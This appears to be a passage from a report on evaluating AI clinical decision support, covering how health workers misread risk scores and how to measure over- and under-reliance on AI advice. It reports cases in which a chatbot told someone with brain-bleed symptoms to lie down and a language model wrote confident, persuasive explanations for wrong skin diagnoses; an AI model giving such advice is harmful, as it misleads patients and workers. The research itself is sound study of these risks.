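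Asking users to think aloud can reveal misreadings that testers would not have predicted. Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, gave 35 community health workers in rural India an app that appeared to diagnose jaundice in newborns. The workers photographed a baby doll coloured yellow, and the app displayed prepared results with pictures explaining them. One worker ignored the percent sign in "95% confidence" and took 95 for a body temperature in Fahrenheit, until the figures of 3% and 2% beside the other pictures confused her. Misreadings found this way in early tests make good wrong answers for multiple-choice questions in the final test.

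Testers can also ask what the user would do next. This question should come first, because later ones may hint at the answer. Testers need other questions too, since a user who misreads the advice may still happen to do the right thing. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, staff who run heart-lung machines tried 15 tasks, and the researchers counted a task as a success if the participant completed it without help. That is a good measure for a task like finding a scan, but some tasks involved interpreting a recommendation, and testers need to compare those interpretations with a right answer.

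### Why the System Usability Scale is not enough

Many usability tests end with the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire that John Brooke created in 1986. *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (2019) reproduces its ten statements. Five are favourable, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", and five are unfavourable, such as "I found the system very cumbersome to use". Users rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Evaluators subtract 1 from each favourable rating, subtract each unfavourable rating from 5, add the ten results and multiply the total by 2.5. Someone who answers 4 to every favourable statement and 2 to every unfavourable one gives the system 75 out of 100. This score is not the percentage of tasks the user completed or of advice they understood, though people often misread it as a percentage.

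None of the statements is about what the output means. The closest is "I felt very confident using the system", and a nurse who confidently misreads 30% as a mild case could strongly agree with it. In *Feasibility of a multimodal AI-based clinical assessment platform in emergency care*, all 20 patients strongly agreed that the platform was easy to use and 12 agreed that the information they received was of high quality, but these answers don't show how many patients understood the information.

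Kortum and Peres found reasonably strong correlations between the scale's usability ratings and task success, in the laboratory and in the field, so a low score is a useful warning of a problem with the interface. But users who misread AI advice may never find out, which leaves them no reason to mark the system down. A high score is therefore much weaker evidence that users understood the advice.

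Users' ratings of their own understanding can be inaccurate. Ngai and colleagues could compare self-ratings with interview scores for nine participants. Six understood the main display better than they thought, but one understood it much less well. Self-ratings can also be lower when a tool gives more information. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants rated their understanding of the tool at 4.68 on average when it displayed figures on its own performance, and 5.20 when it gave a standard clinical score.

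### What "30% risk" can mean

Suppose a ward tool displays "Sepsis risk: 30%". The developers mean that about 30 of every 100 patients with similar readings will develop sepsis within 12 hours. A nurse might instead take 30% as the tool's confidence, conclude that the warning is probably wrong and ignore it. Or she might take it as severity, decide that the patient has mild sepsis and wait for the number to rise. Even if she understands that 30% is the chance of developing sepsis, she may not know what period it covers or whether it is high. If only 2 in 100 patients on her ward normally develop sepsis, 30% is 15 times the usual risk.

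People in several studies have had similar trouble interpreting scores. *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* covers a tool that recommended a mental health referral when the risk of depression after childbirth was above 30%. One patient assumed that preventive treatment would start at 75 or 80. Participants in *An Explainable AI Application (AF'fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients*, a study of an app for people treated for an irregular heartbeat, did not know how to interpret a score of 12. One thought that any score above zero was bad. *Is a score enough?* argues that even a radiologist needs more context to act on a breast cancer score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

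A clearer version of the sepsis message would be:

> Of 100 patients with readings like these, about 30 develop sepsis within 12 hours and 70 do not. Ask a doctor to see this patient within 30 minutes.

A count of people is hard to mistake for confidence or severity. The message also gives the period and the action, which the hospital would have to set. It tells the nurse in advance that most patients who trigger it will not develop sepsis, so she has less reason to see each of those cases as the tool's mistake. If blood results are missing, the message should say so.

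The new wording is accurate only if the tool is well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of patients who receive a score of 30% develop sepsis. Some tools' scores rank patients correctly but do not match actual frequencies, and turning such a score into a count of people would make a false statement easier to understand. Developers should check calibration first, then show each version to half of the nurses and ask how many of ten such patients they expect to develop sepsis by the end of the shift.

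### Numbers and words

Research on diagnostic tests supports using counts. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, a systematic review, found five studies, three of them randomised trials, in which people estimated the chance of disease more accurately from natural frequencies than from probabilities. Natural frequencies are counts of people for whom two things are true, such as having a disease and testing positive. For example, if 2% of patients have sepsis, and a tool flags 90% of them and 10% of the others, the developer could say that, of 1,000 patients, the tool flags 18 who have sepsis and 98 who do not. Users can see more easily from these counts than from the percentages that only 18 of the 116 flagged patients, or about 16%, have sepsis.

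Estimating the chance of disease is hard even for people with clinical training. In one study in the review, 29% of newly qualified doctors estimated it accurately, compared with 15% of more experienced ones. In another, midwives were less likely than obstetricians to give the right answer. Developers therefore cannot assume that a format that works for specialists will work for nurses.

The format can also change how accurate people think a tool is. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* reports a trial in which 329 people saw test statistics as both likelihood ratios and natural frequencies. (A likelihood ratio is how many times more common a result is in people with a condition than in people without it.) Participants found natural frequencies much clearer, but rated the test as less accurate when they saw its statistics that way.

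In *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, doctors preferred probabilities to a hospital warning system's scores, while nurses cared more about how to respond to each score. Displays of uncertainty can confuse staff. Of 44 comments on these displays in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), only five were positive, and one participant asked how the forecast uncertainty differed from the forecast.

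Replacing numbers with words makes the meaning less precise. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviewed 33 studies of laypeople, in which average readings of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% and those of "common" from 34% to 71%. On European drug labels, a "rare" side effect affects fewer than one person in 1,000. Health workers may know the official meanings better, but the patients they talk to probably do not. A chatbot may not help. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, the numbers that language models gave for such words were closer to laypeople's readings than to clinical guidelines.

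### Colours and translation

Colours seem to work well for a simple message about danger. The CRADLE device, which measures blood pressure and pulse in pregnancy and does not use AI, displays a traffic light. Health workers in Nigeria and South Africa all liked the lights, according to *The CRADLE vital signs alert*, and those with the least training found them the most useful. These opinions do not show how often workers read a light correctly. The AI alerts for clinical officers in Kenya also use traffic-light colours.

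Workers who have learned that yellow means a warning may apply that meaning where it does not belong. In Okolo and colleagues' jaundice app, yellow marked the parts of the baby's body that had most influenced the result, and a colour bar explained this. Only one of the 35 workers could make proper use of the bar. Most thought that the highlighted parts had jaundice, although they knew that jaundice affects the whole body. Replacing the colours with circles and written labels helped a few of them. The workers still wanted explanations in the app, which is another reason not to rely on what users say they like. (Whether explanations make people rely on AI more or less is a separate question.)

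Translation can also change the advice. The closest Hindi word to "predicted" can mean "prophecy", and one worker took it to mean that the app's diagnosis was uncertain and a doctor would give the real one. Her view was more accurate than that of a colleague who insisted that a machine can never be wrong. Some ideas may be impossible to convey in translation. *Knowledge and perceptions of risk for cardiovascular disease* describes discussions with residents of a low-income community in South Africa, who did not understand the word "risk" even after a translator had explained it several times, so the researchers had to give up comparing ways of presenting it. Most residents also took a risk score as a yes-or-no forecast of whether they would become ill. Testers should therefore run comprehension tests in the language in which staff work, and ask staff to restate the advice in the language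 they use with patients.

### What the chatbot trial adds

Besides naming the likely condition, the laypeople in Bean and colleagues' chatbot trial had to choose a next step, such as calling an ambulance. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) gives both results for the three models alone and for the people who used them:

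| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right next step | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People who used other sources, such as web searches, chose the right next step about as often as people who used a chatbot. The gap between models and people is smaller for the next step mainly because the models were often wrong about it.

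More than half of the drop in the first row came after the chatbot had named a relevant condition. But final answers alone cannot show whether participants misunderstood a good suggestion or understood it and chose another. Researchers could distinguish the two with a comprehension test, in which every participant reads the same saved chatbot reply and then reports which conditions it names and what it recommends.

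Two participants described symptoms of the same condition, a bleed on the brain, to a chatbot. One mentioned the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly told that person to go to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot advised lying down in a dark room. The second participant could have passed a test of whether they understood this advice and still been in danger from following it.

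### What a comprehension criterion can establish

A developer might require that no participant in the final test misreads the advice in a way that could cause serious harm, and that nearly all of them get all four parts right. Reporting only the average for each part would not show how many participants got all four right. If 90% get each part right, the share who get all four right could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, depending on whether the same people make the mistakes.

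Meeting such a criterion is good evidence that the intended users understand the screen as its designers meant it, at least in that wording and language. If they then follow a seeded error, misreading is probably not the reason. But the criterion doesn't test whether the advice is right for the patient, or whether users could tell if it were wrong.

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, showed mock chatbot replies in four styles to 61 community health workers in India. Half of the replies were wrong. The workers most liked the style that presented advice as the experience of a fellow health worker. They said they would follow 90% of its wrong replies to routine questions and 100% of those to harder ones, though these figures come from only about 20 and 16 decisions. They said they would follow less than 10% of the wrong replies when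 the advice was attributed to the health department.

Wadhwa and colleagues did not test comprehension, but one participant had clearly understood the reply she read. It wrongly stated that a child who misses the measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not have it later. She had never heard of such a rule, but the reply attributed it to a colleague at her own health centre. She agreed to follow it, thinking it might be an update she had not been trained on.

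## Measuring whether trust and reliance are appropriate

The health worker who accepted a false rule about the measles vaccine had understood the rule. To catch errors like hers, testers have to record how often users follow correct advice and how often they follow incorrect advice. Many researchers instead ask people how much they trust the tool, which is easier. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies, of which 16 used qualitative methods such as interviews and four were surveys.

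### What trust questionnaires miss

A trust questionnaire asks users to rate a tool, or a single piece of advice, on a numbered scale. The ratings predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but their ratings explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload. A nurse who doubts a sepsis score may follow it anyway because she has no time to check it.

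Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses measured trust and behaviour on the same cases in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (October 2026). They recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases, each with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. Ten of the recommendations were right and eleven were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. The researchers averaged these three ratings into a trust score. After each case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right and won or lost ten points.

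Trust scores were 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones, after adjustment for other factors. Acceptance was also lower, but the nurses still accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%), compared with 568 of the 680 right ones (84%). A researcher who had only the trust scores might have concluded that the nurses could spot wrong recommendations, and would not have known that they accepted half of them. These figures are averages, so they do not show that any particular nurse distrusted a recommendation and accepted it anyway.

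Ratings of AI in general were even less useful. Participants' general trust in AI, which they rated before the first case, had no clear relationship with their trust in particular recommendations once the researchers accounted for other factors. Answers to the three questions about each recommendation were highly consistent with one another. This suggests that the questions measure the same thing, but it isn't evidence that the answers predict what a nurse will do.

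The experiment has several weaknesses as evidence about work on a ward. The AI was right in only 48% of cases, and participants learned after every case whether it was wrong, which may have made them more wary than usual. 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted the first wrong recommendation, which came after four right ones, but each participant saw only one such case. Half of the participants had 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted 50 unrecorded decisions as rejections. Leaving these decisions out changes the results little, with participants accepting 52% of the wrong recommendations and rejecting 13% of the right ones. Nobody checked that the participants were nurses or physicians.

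Participants also never gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so there is no baseline to show how many of the 374 errors the AI caused.

### Asking for an answer before and after the advice

In the two-stage method, the user reads a case and answers, then sees the advice and answers again, so researchers can see what the advice changed. Raees and Papangelis found this method in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed.

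Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, are the source of the most common pair of measures for this method. Both concern cases in which the user's first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right:

- **Right advice adopted** is the number of cases in which the user switched from a wrong answer to right advice, divided by all cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Its technical name is relative AI reliance, or RAIR.
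- **Own right answers kept** is the number of cases in which the user kept a right answer despite wrong advice, divided by all cases in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. Its technical name is relative self-reliance, or RSR.

A perfect user would score 100% on both measures. Testers need both because someone who follows all advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who ignores all advice scores the reverse.

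Neither measure includes cases in which the user's first answer already matches the AI's advice. In such cases, researchers cannot tell whether the user relied on the AI or reached the same conclusion independently (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*).

### A worked example

Suppose a community health worker faces 100 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to refer a child to hospital, and makes each one before and again after seeing a tool's advice.

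| First answer | Advice | Cases | What she does | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | Keeps her answer | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches in 21 | 21 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | Keeps her answer in 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | | **77** |

She was right in 62 cases before the advice and 77 after it. The tool was right in 80, so she would have done better still by always copying it. She adopted right advice in 21 of 30 cases (70%) and kept her own right answers in 6 of 12 (50%).

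Her overall acceptance rate is the share of cases in which her final answer matches the advice. It is 85%, because she ended up agreeing with the tool in 50 + 21 + 6 + 8 cases. This seems about right for a tool that is right 80% of the time, but much better and much worse users could have the same rate:

| | Worker in the example | Good judge of advice | Poor judge of advice | Accepts everything |
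|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice adopted | 21 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Own right answers kept | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Overall acceptance rate | 85% | 85% | 85% | 100% |
| Right final answers | 77 | 89 | 65 | 80 |

The acceptance rate does not show these differences because it counts switches to right and wrong advice alike. It also includes 58 cases in which the worker had given the tool's answer before she saw it.

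It is better to report acceptance separately for right and wrong advice, as Choudhury and colleagues did. The worker accepted 71 of 80 pieces of right advice (89%) and 14 of 20 pieces of wrong advice (70%). But in eight of those 14 cases she had already made the same mistake herself, so the tool misled her in only six.

Researchers disagree about whether those eight cases are over-reliance. Ten of Raees and Papangelis's 22 experiments used what they call the traditional view, in which any acceptance of wrong advice counts. By that measure, the worker's over-reliance rate is 70%. Another ten used the view of Schemmer and colleagues, in which only harmful switches count. She made six out of a possible 12, so her rate is 50%. Two studies could therefore report different rates for the same behaviour.

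### Relying too little and on the wrong occasions

The traditional view can also lead to the wrong remedy. Of the worker's 23 wrong final answers, 14 came from accepting wrong advice and nine from rejecting right advice, so her main problem appears to be over-reliance. Yet she would have made three more right decisions by accepting all of the tool's advice, which suggests that she relies on it too little. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes this contradiction in published experiments and resolves it by separating how often people follow the AI after disagreeing with it from how well they choose when to do so.

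The worker and the tool disagreed in 42 cases. A perfect user would have switched in the 30 where the tool was right, and made 92 right decisions in total. The worker switched in 27, which is slightly too few. If all 27 switches had been in cases where the tool was right, she would have made 89 right decisions, like the good judge of advice in the table. She therefore lost three right decisions by switching too rarely and 12 by switching in the wrong cases. Encouraging her to trust the tool more would address only the smaller problem.

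This calculation assumes that each case contains enough information for a perfect user to work out who is right. If some cases do not, the best possible score is below 92. Guo and colleagues therefore compare people with an ideal user who has the same information and can still be wrong by chance. If a nurse cannot check a recommendation but knows that such recommendations are right nine times in ten, following it is sensible, even if it turns out to be wrong.

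### Telling good advice from bad

Psychologists use signal detection theory to analyse tasks such as spotting a blip on a radar screen. It separates how well people can tell a signal from noise and how ready they are in general to report one. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to advice. When advice contradicts people's first answer, the hit rate *H* is how often they follow it if it is right, and the false-alarm rate *F* is how often they follow it if it is wrong. For the worker in the example, *H* is 70% and *F* is 50%.

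The calculation converts each rate into a *z* score, the number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve at which that share of the curve lies to the left. A rate of 50% has a *z* score of 0, and a rate of 70% has one of 0.52. Two formulas then describe the user:

- Discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- Response bias: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A *d′* of zero means that a person cannot tell right advice from wrong, and higher values mean that they can do so better. *c* is negative for someone who tends to accept advice and positive for someone who tends to reject it. The worker's *d′* is 0.52 and her *c* is −0.26, so she is a weak judge of advice and slightly inclined to accept it.

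Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, some by dermatologists and endoscopists and many by laypeople. When AI advice contradicted them, people on average adopted it in only 34% of cases where it was right, and kept their own right answers in 80% of cases where it was wrong. These averages give a *d′* of about 0.43, close to the worker's, even though the rates themselves look very different from hers. The main difference is in *c*, which is about +0.63. People in these datasets were much more reluctant than she was to change their minds, and about equally poor at knowing when they should.

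Changing a tool can make people more or less willing to accept its advice without improving their judgement. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that measures of accuracy and agreement do not reveal such shifts. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was displayed. But people overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers therefore warned against concluding that the explanations had helped people tell right advice from wrong.

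How readily a person should accept advice depends on how accurate the tool is. Berger and colleagues found that when an AI is more accurate than its user, accepting most of its advice improves results even for someone who judges advice poorly. With a *d′* of 0.52, the worker in the example could raise her score from 77 to about 80 by accepting nearly everything, but she could not get much higher by changing only how readily she accepts advice. On a test that measures only accuracy, she would do best by hardly checking the advice.

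Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies signal detection to people who check AI-assisted work, and describes over-reliance as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes. In the example, always switching to the tool's answer after a disagreement would correct 30 wrong answers and make 12 right ones wrong. If all errors do equal harm, this is better than never switching. But if each newly wrong answer does more than two and a half times as much harm as each missed correction, the worker's patients would be better off if she never switched. This could easily be true if the 12 are children with meningitis whom the tool would keep at home.

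The formulas also fail when a user accepts all the wrong advice or none of it, because a rate of 0% or 100% has an infinite *z* score. This happens often in tests with few seeded errors. The usual correction adds half a case to the number accepted and one case to the total. Someone who follows none of three pieces of wrong advice then has a false-alarm rate of 0.5 ÷ 4, or 12.5%.

### Numerical estimates

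Some advice is a number, and users can move part of the way towards it. Suppose a clinical officer needs a child's weight to work out a dose and has no scales. She guesses 10 kg, a phone app estimates 14 kg from a photograph, and she settles on 11 kg. The weight of advice is the distance she moved divided by the distance between her first estimate and the advice:

(final − first) ÷ (advice − first) = (11 − 10) ÷ (14 − 10) = 0.25

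Zero means she ignored the app and 1 means she adopted its figure. A negative value means she moved away from the advice. Some researchers use absolute distances, which makes a move away from the advice look the same as a move towards it. The measure is undefined if the first estimate equals the advice, and it becomes erratic if the two are close. If she had guessed 13.9 kg and then settled on 13.5 kg, her weight of advice would be −4.

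The measure does not show whether she was right to move. If the child weighs 14 kg, she should have moved further, and if the child weighs 10 kg, she should have stayed where she was. Testers therefore also need the true weight to compare her error before and after the advice.

If neither the user nor the app tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, the best average weight to give the app over many children is the user's error variance divided by the sum of both error variances. If an officer's errors have a standard deviation of 2 kg and the app's errors have a standard deviation of 1 kg, she should give the app a weight of 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8. If she gives it 0.25 on average, she relies on it too little.

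### How the measures can mislead

In the two-stage method, a nurse who has already committed to a diagnosis may defend it, or she may examine the case more carefully than she would have if she had seen the advice from the start. Many real tools show their advice before the user has formed an opinion. The reluctance to switch that Berger and colleagues found may therefore partly result from the two-stage method.

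Testers could check whether committing to a first answer makes people stubborn by adding two groups, one that sees the advice from the start and one that never sees it. In the worked example, people without advice would be right in 50 of the 80 cases where the tool is right, and people with advice in 71. If nobody abandons a right answer that the tool supports, the advice has corrected 21 of 30 possible errors, or 70%. A clearly higher figure here than in the two-stage group would suggest that committing to an answer does make people stubborn. The assumption that nobody abandons a right answer is not always safe, since some of the endoscopy experts described earlier did abandon right answers that the AI supported.

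People's first answers may also stop being independent of the tool. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 laypeople to decide whether fictional patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version of their AI was trained on data with too many dengue cases. The researchers noticed that using the AI repeatedly could influence people's answers to new cases before they saw its advice. Someone who has picked up the tool's tendencies will agree with it more often from the start, and the two-stage method will record this as agreement rather than reliance.

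Chance can make users look better than they are. If the worker in the example settled every disagreement by tossing a coin, she would on average adopt 50% of right advice, keep 50% of her own right answers and make 71 right decisions. Her actual score for keeping right answers is no better than that. If she switched at random but as often as she really does, in 27 of 42 disagreements, she would make about 74 right decisions. Her judgement of the advice therefore adds only about three right decisions in 100. A quick check is to add the percentage of right advice adopted to the percentage of own right answers kept. Her total is 120, whereas anyone who switched at random, however often, would average 100.

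The two-stage method also makes the shortage of seeded errors worse, because the share of their own right answers that users keep includes only cases in which the first answer was right. If 15 users each judge 20 cases with a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, they make 15 decisions about wrong advice. If they are right 62% of the time on their own, only about nine of those decisions count. Users who accepted all the advice would be right 95% of the time and look excellent, and only those nine decisions could show that they never resist a mistake.

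Comparing groups of users is also difficult because nurses and specialists give right first answers on different cases, and the nurses' right answers probably include fewer hard ones. Nurses might keep a high share of their right answers because those cases were easy. They would also have more cases in which they and the tool were both wrong, which Schemmer and colleagues' two measures leave out. Testers comparing groups should report results for the same cases, including those in which the user and the tool were both wrong.

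### A score that corrects for chance

In *Under what influence* (February 2026), Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues tried to solve several of these problems with a wider set of measures. One of them, which they call appropriate reliance, uses every case in the test. It counts a case as a success if the user switched to right advice or gave a right final answer despite wrong advice. When the user's first answer, the advice and the final answer all agree, the case is a success only if the user became more confident in a right answer or less confident in a wrong one.

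A second score, appropriate influence, corrects this for chance:

1 − (1 − *R*) ÷ (1 − *E*)

Here *R* is the observed rate of appropriate reliance, and *E* is the rate that would occur if the user's decisions were unrelated to the AI's. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative score is worse than chance.

The researchers applied their measures to four earlier studies and report a total of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the groups they describe add up to 314 people. The AI was right in 70% to 80% of cases, and everyone answered before and after seeing its advice.

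| Task | Clinicians | Final answers that match the AI | Switches to the AI's answer, as a share of all cases | Appropriate reliance | Appropriate influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 7% | 51% | −0.05 |
| Heart traces | 21 | 79% | 10% | 52% | 0.04 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 72% | 19% | 46% | −0.22 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 71% | 3% | 28% | −0.59 |

Agreement with the AI was high in every study, but mostly because people had already reached the same answer before seeing its advice. The radiologists who read knee scans matched the AI in 71% of cases and switched to its answer in only 3%. Campagner and colleagues conclude that the radiologists ignored correct advice too often. Final answers that matched the AI could also be wrong, as 27% were in the heart-trace study.

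The chance-corrected score is harder to interpret. In the X-ray study, the orthopaedists' odds of a right answer doubled after they saw the AI's advice, yet their score was −0.22, which seems to mean that the AI influenced them badly. The rule about confidence may explain part of this. A radiologist who correctly sees a torn ligament and rates her confidence at 6 out of 6 cannot become more confident when the AI agrees, so the case counts as a failure. The knee radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own, so there may have been many such cases. Justified confidence may partly explain why they scored 28% for appropriate reliance, when about 55% was expected by chance. The X-ray result also comes from only seven people who read 12 images each.

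For a test of trained non-specialists, the counts behind these scores are probably more useful than the scores. A table of first answers, advice and final answers, like the one for the health worker, shows how many patients the advice helped and how many it harmed. Other researchers can use the table to calculate acceptance rates, the share of right advice that users adopted, the share of their own right answers that they kept, and *d′*. They can also apply a different definition of over-reliance. Campagner and colleagues' two scores also require each user's confidence before and after the advice.

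Such a table still works only if each piece of advice is either right or wrong and the user either follows it or does not. Raees and Papangelis note that most measures of reliance share this limitation, which makes them a poor fit for generative AI. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a chatbot's reply can be partly right, and Choudhury and colleagues cite a study in which intensive care clinicians accepted some parts of an AI's treatment advice, rejected others or delayed acting. Testers can partly address this by dividing a reply into separate recommendations. If a chatbot tells a health worker to test a feverish child for malaria, give paracetamol and come back in two days, and the child has a stiff neck, the first two recommendations may be harmless and the third could be fatal. A health worker who followed only the first two would score badly on a simple count of advice accepted, although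 she was right to reject the third.

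## What users do when the advice is wrong

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested what happens when an AI prediction contradicts a patient's own data. They recruited 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) reports that each participant reviewed ten patients on a remote monitoring screen showing vital signs, laboratory results and basic details, and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Good judgement meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

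The participants worked under four conditions: with no AI, with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, with annotations that highlighted relevant data, and with both the prediction and the annotations.

### A prediction can outweigh the patient's data

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that, compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

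These percentages measure how far the AI shifted people's concern, not how many more mistakes they made. Each shift is a share of the gap between people's ratings of emergency and non-emergency patients when they had no AI. For example, if nurses without AI give emergency patients an average of 7 and other patients an average of 4, the gap is 3 points. A misleading prediction that lowers their rating of an emergency patient from 7 to 4 shifts their concern by 100% of the gap, so they rate a patient in danger like one who is stable. A shift of 120% would lower the rating to 3.4, below that of a typical stable patient.

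If a tool gave the best kind of prediction for nine patients in ten and the worst kind for the tenth, it would still improve judgement by about 43% on average, using the midpoints of the two ranges (0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108). But the tenth patient might have been better off without the tool. Morey and colleagues found that the algorithm performed poorly on some cases that participants without AI handled easily, and that misleading predictions led people to misjudge those same cases.

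Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Rayo said that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Annotations alone influenced participants in the same directions, but less strongly.

Further analyses by Morey and colleagues suggest that participants could not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong, and that the predictions changed how they thought about the patient. The researchers do not attribute the results to laziness or a conscious decision to leave the judgement to the AI. If they are right, telling nurses to try harder would not help much.

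The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how nurses in general would respond. Participants also rated their concern but did not have to act on it. A nurse who rated a patient 3 might still have gone to check on them.

### Written explanations persuade laypeople, right or wrong

Users can follow the argument in a written explanation and look for a flaw, so it might seem more useful than highlighted data. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis. *Nature Medicine* published it on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

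In one experiment, 623 members of the public with no medical background judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two, close to its real accuracy. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence level. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, some saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and some read an explanation by GPT-4V, an early language model that could analyse images.

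The AI raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, mostly because people recognised more of the harmless moles. The table gives the change in accuracy for each display, in percentage points.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
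| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation had the largest effect in both directions. Compared with a bare prediction, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. It came out best overall only because the AI was usually right. By average accuracy, it would stay ahead of the bare prediction until the AI was wrong in about 42% of cases, but that calculation treats a missed melanoma as no worse than an unnecessary visit to a doctor. The differences in the last column could also be due to chance. The extra loss from written explanations when the AI was wrong was only modestly statistically significant, and it was one of many comparisons.

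One example shows why laypeople found the misleading explanations hard to resist. The AI had mistaken an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and the language model's explanation was that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but atypical moles can be irregular too. A layperson who checked the explanation against the photograph would probably have found it convincing. Xu and colleagues report that the explanations rarely cited features that were absent, and more often relied on ones that were only partly present or hard to make out.

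Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, participants trusted poor written explanations more than poor heat maps or poor sets of similar images. When the AI was wrong, written explanations weakened the link between how confident people were and how often they were right. Xu and colleagues say that their instructions to the model may have encouraged a confident tone, so a model that expressed more doubt might do less harm.

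### Why the doctors in the skin study looked resistant

In a second experiment, 153 primary care doctors looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was right about 79% of the time, and its wrong predictions made almost no difference to the doctors' accuracy. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Xu's explanation that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while laypeople use it to form an opinion.

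That may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it, because the doctors' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy could not fall much. If a doctor mistakes a Lyme disease rash for eczema, then changes her answer to psoriasis because the AI wrongly suggests it, she has accepted wrong advice but her score stays at zero. The laypeople had only two options, so they lost a point whenever they accepted wrong advice. Measuring how well the doctors resisted wrong advice would require counting how often they adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

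Xu and colleagues say that the two experiments are not directly comparable, so they also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. They classed participants as deferential if they never answered correctly when the AI was wrong. After adjustment for other factors, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13). This comparison is fairer than the one with laypeople, though someone can also be classed as deferential because they find the photographs difficult.

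Written explanations affected the doctors differently. They gained less accuracy from them than from a bare prediction, though the difference could be chance, but their confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI. Nor was their resistance fixed. When doctors saw the AI's answer and its written explanation before giving their own diagnosis, the share who were deferential was 19 points higher. (Whether tools should ask for the user's answer first is a question of remedies.)

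The laypeople were not health workers, and the doctors had far more training than most clinical officers or nurses. Trained non-specialists fall somewhere between the two groups, but neither experiment shows where.

### Doctors misled by a language model

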